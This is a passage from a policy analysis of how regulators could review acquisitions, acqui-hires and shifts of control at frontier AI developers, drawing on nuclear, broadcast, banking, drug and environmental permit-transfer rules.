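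Either figure is far above the $133.9 million threshold at which companies had to notify the US antitrust agencies of a merger in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). But the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires this notice, covers acquisitions of voting shares, assets and controlling interests in unincorporated businesses, as a legal analysis on Mondaq explains. Companies often conclude that hiring people and taking a nonexclusive license is none of these. MLex (2026) reported that the FTC may then learn of the deal only after it is complete.

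The agencies can still investigate a deal that nobody reported. In January 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it was beginning to check whether companies were using these deals to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). He raised the subject again in March, when the FTC asked for public comments on its notification rules (Fortes, 2026). By June he thought the agency had become better at finding such deals early, but it was still studying whether its powers were sufficient.

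Soon after the Groq deal was announced, the Justice Department began investigating whether Nvidia had structured it to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia defended the deal as good for innovation and consumers. Under a federal rule that Warren and Blumenthal quote, the agencies disregard any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" notification and look at the substance of the transaction. To apply the rule, the agencies have to show that Nvidia chose the deal's form for that purpose, whereas the CMA needed to show only what Microsoft had acquired.

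Reuters reported in September, citing the *New York Times*, that the department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to undo the deal. By then Nvidia had announced a processor that used Groq's technology.

### If Anthropic's founders leave

Control of a developer can also change without a buyer, a license or a new employer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes an unusual division of power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. A separate company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Holders of the ordinary Class A shares have the other 49.9 percent.

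Lichtenberg reported in *Fortune* that the founders' share disappears once their holding company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. The public shareholders would then decide the matters the founders had controlled, such as whether to approve a merger. The trust would still choose most of the board.

Rules about share purchases or transfers of the facility would not apply to this event, because nobody would have bought anything and the models and computers would stay where they were. A bank-style threshold could also miss the shift in votes if it applied only to each class of shares separately. An investor with 12 percent of the Class A shares would go from about 6 percent of the general vote to about 12 percent when the founders' share disappeared, but would still hold 12 percent of the class. A threshold based on total votes would capture the change.

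A test of de facto control might apply. Anthropic could argue that control had never moved, since the trust chose most of the directors before and after, but the founders would have lost their power to block a merger. The nearest precedent is the Storer proxy contest, in which the FCC required consent but used its simpler procedure. The agency might well treat the end of the founders' control the same way.

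The clearest trigger would be a list of specific changes in a company's governance, like the one in OpenAI's agreement with California. A similar rule for Anthropic could name the loss of the Class F share. It would have to require Anthropic itself to report, because there would be no acquirer to file a notice. If Anthropic had to report as soon as the number of founders fell below three, the regulator could use the 90-day period to consider new conditions, though it could not make anyone stay.

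Power could also shift before that point. The founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the vote whether seven founders remain or three, so each departure leaves the same voting power with fewer people. If most of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes are split the same way as those of the Class A shareholders. A regulator that waited for the share to disappear would miss both changes.

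### Reviewing moves of capability

One remedy is to require review when the regulated capability moves, whoever owns the companies involved. For a frontier developer, such a rule could apply when another company receives a copy of a licensed model's weights, takes on most of the team that trained it, or starts training its successor. The regulator could then review a deal like Microsoft's before the staff moved. The rule would not cover the end of founder control at Anthropic unless the founders took their colleagues to a rival. A regulator would therefore still need a test of who controls the company.

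The main burden on companies would be uncertainty. Under the CMA's guidance, no single factor necessarily decides whether a set of assets is an enterprise. This flexibility makes the rule harder to evade, but it also makes it harder for a company to know whether the rule applies. Microsoft disputed the CMA's view throughout the investigation, which it could do without breaking the law. Under an approval regime, a company that wrongly concluded the rule didn't apply and closed its deal without approval would have acted illegally.

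A numerical threshold would be clearer, but companies could evade it. Suppose 60 people trained a model and a rival needed consent to hire half of them within a year. The rival could hire 29 and stop, or have a friendly company hire the rest. Rules on acting in concert, like those in bank law, would help with the second tactic but not the first.

The threshold would also interfere with ordinary hiring. AI companies compete hard for skilled staff, and a rival might recruit from the same developer for months without any plan to take it over. The thirtieth person to receive an offer would have to wait for a regulator's decision because of 29 other people's choices. The threshold could also delay staff who all need new jobs at once because their employer has failed. Staff who left because they thought their employer was careless about safety could face the same review as staff recruited by a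 company trying to escape safety conditions.

A better rule would probably depend on whether the two companies made an agreement, not on how many employees moved. Microsoft paid Inflection for a license and a waiver, which companies do not normally do when they recruit. A regulator could require review whenever a company pays a frontier developer for its technology or for permission to hire its staff, and leave individual job changes alone. The rule would need an exception for ordinary customers, since many businesses license AI models just to use them. A company could avoid the rule by hiring the team without paying the developer, but it would then risk the lawsuits that Microsoft paid to prevent, and the developer's investors would have good reason to sue because they would receive nothing.

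The timing of the review matters more for AI than for banking or television. A regulator can order someone to sell a block of shares or a station, but it cannot order researchers to return to their old employer or forget what they learned there. It could order a company to delete a copy of the weights, but would struggle to confirm that no other copies remained. If the review came after the people and the model had moved, the regulator could realistically only impose conditions on the company that now had them.

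## What an approval regime for AI developers would need

Regulators review changes in ownership of reactors, radio stations and banks in three different ways, and an AI law would have to choose one or combine parts of them.

| | Reactors (NRC) | Radio licenses (FCC) | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Direct or indirect transfer of the license, or of any right under it | Assignment or transfer of control, including de facto control | Power to direct the bank, or 25 percent of a class of voting shares, with a presumption from 10 percent in some cases |
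| Test | The buyer is qualified and the transfer is lawful | The transfer serves the public interest | None of the statute's grounds for disapproval applies |
| Effect of silence | The deal cannot close | The deal cannot close | The deal may close after 60 days, or up to 180 with extensions |
| Conditions | Existing ones carry over, and the NRC can add more | Existing ones carry over, and the FCC often adds conditions or accepts promises | Existing orders carry over, and new conditions are uncommon |
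| Sanction for closing without consent | Fines, orders or loss of the license | Fines, an order to sell, or loss of the license | Daily fines or a forced sale of the shares |

### A permission the developer cannot do without

A review has force only if a company that closes a deal without consent loses something it needs. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes three stages at which the government could require a license: setting up a large computing cluster, training a model, and deploying it.

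Large computing clusters are hard to hide, but they often belong to a company other than the AI developer. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold the license for the data center, and OpenAI would hold the licenses for training and deployment. Someone could then buy OpenAI without affecting Microsoft's license.

A deployment license would miss models that a developer uses only internally. If it covered only a model's initial release, a later buyer of the model wouldn't need one. A training license would apply during the period when a thief might steal an unfinished model, but a buyer that only runs finished models wouldn't need one. A training license would also need a threshold, which the campaign group ControlAI proposes setting at 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act, so it would bring more companies and more of their sales under review.

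The best fit for ownership review is probably a continuing license, held by the company, to possess or operate frontier models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating the developer as a whole because some risks, such as the handling of secret algorithms and sabotage by insiders, have little to do with the properties of any one model. A new owner could change how a company handles both within weeks. The drawback is that a company-wide license gives officials much more power over the company than a test of each model would.

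Congress would almost certainly have to create the license. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that courts would not let an agency claim such an important power without new legislation. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that an approval system with proper procedures would survive a challenge. The law is not fully settled, because a leading 1990s case on software as speech is not binding precedent. They also advise Congress to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company would have a stronger claim to a hearing before losing a license it already holds than before being denied its first.

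### Safety duties written down before a sale

The regulator would need to write the main safety duties into the license when first granting it. Once a sale is under way, the parties want a quick decision, and the staff who know which promises mattered may be leaving.

The regulator could rely on general standards. The advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes that the federal government hold every covered developer's published safety framework to minimum standards. These would also apply to a new owner, but the owner could still withdraw any promises the seller had made beyond the minimum. The regulator could preserve more of these promises by copying parts of each framework into that developer's license. Developers would then have a reason to promise less, so the regulator should probably copy only the parts it relied on when it granted the license.

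These conditions would be harder to write than those for a reactor. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed federal framework covered the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds or institutions for assessing developers. Smith likewise writes that the science of AI evaluation is in its infancy.

A condition to "keep catastrophic risk low" would be almost impossible to enforce against a new owner. The first conditions should concern things an inspector can check, such as who can copy the weights, whether outside testers examined a model before its release, and which official can stop a release. A careless company could satisfy them all on paper, but a regulator could at least prove a breach. The wording should also cover preparations, as Farmington's promise to consult the Federal Reserve did, so that the regulator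 can act before a new owner has dismantled the safety team.

### What should trigger a review

The bank thresholds would be the easiest to borrow, but the law would also need a de facto control test for investors such as cloud companies, and a way for companies to get a ruling in advance when it was unclear whether an investor had control. A presumption of control at 10 percent would affect index funds once a developer was publicly traded, so those funds would need passivity agreements like Vanguard's.

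Control can also change without a new investor. The Vermont Association of Broadcasters' *This Week at the FCC* describes a Mississippi radio station where one of three owners bought out the other two. The FCC found that control had changed without its approval. An AI rule should require the developer itself to report such changes. It should also cover agreements that move a model or its team to another company, as in Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

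A developer reorganizing under the same owner could file a short form, as companies do at the FCC. SpaceX's purchase of xAI shows why the form should cover more than who is in control. The developer could also have to report whether the safety staff's budget, computing power or authority will change, and any such change would lead to a full review.

### A test of the acquirer

The Change in Bank Control Act requires the banking agency to investigate the competence, experience, integrity and finances of each person behind a purchase, check the buyer's information independently, and write a report. An AI regulator could follow the same procedure for five subjects.

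| Subject | What the buyer would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | Its systems meet the standard in the license | The regulator needs expert testers |
| Safety staff | Who will do the work after closing, and who can stop a release | Staff can resign after the approval |
| Money | It can pay for security and testing for several years | Large companies pass more easily |
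| Record | How it has dealt with past incidents and regulators | New companies have little history |
| Foreign control | Who abroad could direct the company | CFIUS may already be reviewing the deal |

Regulators should examine debt especially closely, as they do in banking, because an owner with large loans to repay may cut spending that brings in no revenue.

Reviewing foreign control could take the longest. When an FCC application involves enough foreign ownership, a group of federal agencies reviews it separately. According to JD Supra's *FCC Approvals on Upcoming Mergers and Acquisitions*, that review takes up to 120 days once the applicant's answers are complete, and the group can add another 90. An AI law should let the regulator use CFIUS's findings where they exist instead of repeating the investigation.

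Congress would have to decide whether to compare the buyer with a fixed standard or with the seller. Requiring a buyer to be at least as careful as the seller would make the most careful developers the hardest to sell, which would give their investors a reason to object to good safety practices. A fixed standard would avoid this problem. The conditions imposed on the seller would carry over to the buyer in any case, so the regulator would only need to ask whether the buyer could meet them.

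### A deadline, and what happens if the regulator misses it

If a deal can't close without explicit consent, officials can block it by delaying their decision. The FCC's 180-day target for decisions gives applicants no rights. RCR Wireless' *FCC license-transfer process scrutinized* reported a complaint from two senators that about 124 deals had waited longer than that in the agency's wireless bureau alone. That was equal to only 0.3 percent of the 40,879 applications the bureau approved in 1999. Long delays were therefore rare, but they probably fell mostly on complicated deals, and the sale of a frontier developer would usually be complicated.

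A bill reproduced by Bill Sponsor went to the other extreme by approving a deal without conditions if the FCC missed a 180-day deadline and no court extended it. A buyer would then do better if the agency ran out of time than if it finished the review and imposed conditions.

An AI law could set different rules for the parts of a sale that a regulator can reverse and the parts it can't. Shares could be transferred if the regulator hadn't objected within 60 days of a complete notice, or within 180 days if it gave reasons for needing longer. Existing conditions would stay in force, so a regulator that missed the deadline would lose only its chance to add new ones. But the model weights could not leave the seller's secure systems without the regulator's written consent. A buyer still waiting for that consent after 180 days could ask a court to order the regulator to decide. This would be more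 complicated than a single deadline, and a buyer could briefly own a company whose models it couldn't move.

The law should also say who can challenge a decision. According to the eCFR's *Procedures for filing, processing, publishing, and acting on notices*, people who comment on the purchase of a bank gain no right to appeal. At the FCC, those who file a petition to deny can go to court. The bank rule is faster, but only a rejected buyer can challenge the agency, so nobody can challenge an approval that is too lenient. Letting a state attorney general appeal could be a reasonable compromise.

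### Conditions that carry over, and a limit on new ones

A share sale would leave the license's conditions in place. For other deals, the license should bar the developer from giving model weights to any company that has not accepted the same conditions. That would cover both an asset sale and a nonexclusive license of the weights, without anyone having to decide which company counted as the developer's successor.

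Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, the bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, would bind successors, as well as anyone who knew of an order and acted together with the developer in the restricted activity. A permanent license could use the same language to cover a friendly company that took over the seller's work.

Only the regulator should be able to change a license condition. This would create extra work for both sides, since a developer may revise its tests many times a year. As with reactor licenses, the license could contain the main duties and leave the details to procedures the company can change.

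The regulator should be able to add a condition only if it addresses a safety risk that the sale creates or increases. If a buyer had weak security, for example, the regulator could require it to keep the model on the seller's systems until it improved its own security. The regulator could not ask for lower prices or different hiring policies, as the FCC has. It also could not use the sale to obtain safety improvements that the developer already needed. It would have to seek those through general rules or a license amendment, which would be slower but would not depend on a company being for sale.

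Private bargaining is a related problem. Furchtgott-Roth (2025), a former FCC commissioner, argues that the agency has no statutory authority to review mergers and that its review process is only partly public. His first point is hard to apply to the licenses themselves, since section 310(d) expressly requires the agency to review their transfer, but his argument may limit how much of the rest of a merger the FCC can consider. His second point suggests that an AI regulator should publish any promise it intends to rely on and allow at least two weeks for comment before it decides.

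### A sanction that still matters after closing

The Change in Bank Control Act sets fines of up to $5,000 a day, rising to as much as $1 million a day for someone who knowingly breaks the law and causes a substantial loss or makes a substantial gain, before any adjustment for inflation. The FRONTIER Act would go further for emergency orders, with fines of up to $10 million a day and prison terms of up to 10 years for willful violations.

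Even a fine of $10 million a day might not deter the largest buyers. The fines would take about 68 years to reach $250 billion, the value SpaceX's purchase put on xAI. A forced sale of the shares, as in banking, would be a stronger threat, but it would come too late if the buyer had already copied the weights.

An AI law should therefore require the companies to stay separate until the regulator consents, and bar a buyer that ignores this from voting its shares. The regulator could also forbid the combined company to train or release new models until it complied. That would take away much of what the buyer paid for without cutting off customers who rely on existing models. It would still be a severe penalty in a fast-moving industry, so a court should be able to review it quickly.

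### Notice plus a written assumption of duties

A lighter regime would let the sale go ahead if the buyer agreed in writing to take on the seller's duties. Drug regulation already works this way. According to FindLaw's *Change in ownership of an application*, the seller of an approved drug application tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it has transferred all its rights, and the buyer commits to the "agreements, promises, and conditions" the seller made in the application. The buyer must also either state that it has a complete copy of the file or request one from the FDA. For generic drugs, FDA staff check that the documents are complete, according to GaBI Online's *FDA's new MAPP explains route for changing ownership of generic drug applications*.

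The FDA rule covers promises as well as formal conditions, so it can preserve commitments that would not bind a reactor's buyer. But it does not require a review of the buyer's fitness, and the companies file their documents at the time of the transfer rather than before it.

The current holder of a permit to discharge wastewater into rivers and other waters must give the regulator at least 30 days' notice of a transfer, according to FindLaw's *Transfer of permits*. The notice must include a written agreement that sets the date on which responsibility and liability pass to the buyer. The transfer then takes effect automatically unless the regulator announces that it intends to modify the permit or revoke and reissue it.

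Environmental law sets stricter transfer requirements for greater hazards. The buyer of a well that injects fluids underground must also show that it can meet its financial responsibilities, according to the eCFR. Wells that inject hazardous waste, or carbon dioxide for long-term storage, cannot use the automatic procedure. The owner of a hazardous waste facility needs written approval before a sale, and the buyer must submit a revised permit application at least 90 days before the sale, according to FindLaw. By this logic, a developer whose models could help someone make a weapon would need a full review, while notice and assumption might be enough for a developer of less capable models.

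Both of the lighter rules depend on an existing permission. A company can't lawfully sell a new drug without an approved application, or discharge pollutants from a factory pipe into a river without a permit. If the buyer refuses to accept the duties, it hasn't properly acquired the permission that makes the business worth buying. The application approved by the FDA also records what the seller promised. A frontier developer has no equivalent permission or record, so if a rule only required the buyer to "assume the seller's duties", the buyer could dispute what those duties were and would have little to lose by refusing them.

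New York's disclosure statement could serve as part of an approval regime, because a large developer will need a current one to operate in the state. The legislature could require the statement to list the developer's safety commitments and require any new owner to sign those commitments before running the model. The legislature would also have to cover buyers that did not train the model, raise the $1,000 daily penalty, and stop buyers from rewriting the commitments immediately after signing.

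### What is possible without a license

Congress seems unlikely to create a license soon. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). For now, anyone who wants safety duties to survive a sale has to rely on contracts, government purchasing and the courts.

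A cloud company has the most bargaining power, because a developer that doesn't own data centers needs a cloud company's to train a model. The cloud company could write a contract that requires the developer to keep certain safety practices and lets the cloud company end the service if a new owner drops them. But only the cloud company could enforce those terms, and it might waive them to keep a large customer, or might itself be the company buying the developer.

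Governments can put similar terms in their contracts for AI services. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to make rules for the AI systems their own agencies buy or use. A state could buy only from developers that agreed to make any acquirer sign the same safety terms before closing. A developer that didn't need the state's business could ignore this, and an acquirer could give up the contract rather than accept the terms. Several large states acting together would have much more influence.

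An attorney general can sometimes obtain a broader agreement, but needs a legal claim to bargain with. California and Delaware had one because OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit. A better version of their agreement would cover asset sales and require OpenAI to obtain a buyer's signature before closing. Most other developers aren't controlled by a charity, so an attorney general would have to start with a lawsuit. Lau and colleagues report, for example, that Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If the court agreed and extended its order to successors, the order would work much like a license condition, though for only one company.

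The leaders of several AI companies also signed a safety accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Signatories to such an accord could agree not to sell a frontier model to anyone who hadn't joined it. This would place little burden on them, but a company under financial pressure could break the promise unless it was part of an enforceable contract.

### One developer sold under four different rules

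Suppose a developer called Ardley has one frontier model and four safety duties:

- It must report serious incidents within three days. A statute requires this of anyone who operates a frontier model.
- It must let outside testers examine each new model before release. This is in the safety framework that Ardley filed with the state, which it must follow but may rewrite.
- It must store the model's weights on computers with no internet connection. This is a term of its contract with a government agency.
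- It will spend a tenth of its computing power on safety research. Ardley promised this on its website.

A company called Corran buys the model and the computers, and hires the staff. It does not want the government contract, so Ardley keeps it. The table assumes that, under a full approval regime, the testing and storage duties would already be conditions of Ardley's license.

| | No rule | Notice only | Notice plus assumption | Full approval |
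|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Outside testing | Lost | Lost | Survives until Corran rewrites it | Survives |
| Offline storage | Lost | Lost | Lost | Survives |
| Safety research | Lost | Lost | Lost | Survives only if the regulator adds it |
| Wait before closing | None | None | 30 days | Up to 180 days or longer |

Notice alone changes nothing in the first four rows. The state learns who has the model, which could help officials investigate later, but the rule adds no duties for Corran.

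Under the assumption rule, Corran takes on every duty in Ardley's state filing. That preserves outside testing but not the storage rule or the research promise, because Ardley made those commitments elsewhere. If the law had required Ardley to list all four duties in its filing, Corran would have had to accept all of them. A law could therefore provide much of the benefit of full approval, with less burden, by requiring a complete list and controlling later changes to it.

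Unlike a signature, full approval still lets the regulator refuse Corran if its security is too weak to protect the weights, and add a condition if the sale creates a new risk. For example, if Corran planned to move all of Ardley's safety researchers to product work, the regulator could make the research promise a condition of its consent. If Corran planned no such change, the limit on new conditions would probably prevent that condition, and the promise would be lost even under the strictest of the four rules.

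If Corran had bought Ardley's shares instead, all four duties would still have applied after the sale, even without a rule, but Corran could eventually have dropped all of them except incident reporting.

### Objections to reviewing owners

Delay could be dangerous if a developer is running out of money. Its best engineers may leave within weeks, and it may stop paying for the security that protects its weights. A six-month review could then cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Bank law lets regulators act immediately when a bank is about to fail, without waiting for public comments or the state regulator's views. An AI regulator could similarly give a rescuer temporary consent to fund and run the company, while requiring the weights to stay where they are until it finishes a full review. Some buyers might wait for a crisis to get easier treatment, but they would risk losing the staff and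 would still face the full review afterwards. The greater difficulty is that a rescuer may not want to invest before it knows whether it can keep the company.

Officials could also use the power to approve owners as a political weapon, and the FCC's recent record shows that this risk is real. The best protection is to limit officials' bargaining power with a fixed list of grounds for refusal, a deadline, published promises and prompt court review. Bank regulators work under most of these limits, and their decisions have been much less controversial than the FCC's. Officials could still hint that a company should withdraw its application or change its behavior, and companies may prefer to comply quietly. But the government already put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 without a licensing law, and a statute would at least have given the companies a standard to cite in court.

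Conditions that only a regulator can change may become outdated. A license might require a test that every new model passes easily, or forbid a better method of storing weights because the engineers who wrote the condition did not know about it. The new owner would have to keep spending money on a useless procedure. Automatic expiry would be a poor solution, since conditions can end while they are still needed. Comcast's conditions expired while the company still had the same incentives. A better solution would be to state each duty's purpose in the license and put the technical method in regulations. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review the minimum standards for safety frameworks at least once a year, and the same review could cover these methods. A developer could also propose a replacement method and get a decision within a fixed time, but only if the agency had enough engineers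 to judge the proposals.

Finally, the review might discourage good buyers. A cautious company may decide that the purchase isn't worth the legal costs, disclosures and delay, while a more reckless one goes ahead. The cautious company might also have better safety practices than the seller and not want to run the seller's alongside its own. The regulator could make the process easier by giving a short review to buyers that already hold a license and have a good record, and by accepting their practices in place of the seller's if they protect the public at least as well. The Federal Reserve can clear a bank purchase before the 60 days are over. There is little evidence on how many good buyers such reviews deter. If a developer has several possible buyers, losing one may not matter much. If only one company can afford the purchase, as may often be true of the largest developers, the regulator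 may have to choose between accepting a weak buyer with strict conditions and letting the developer fail.
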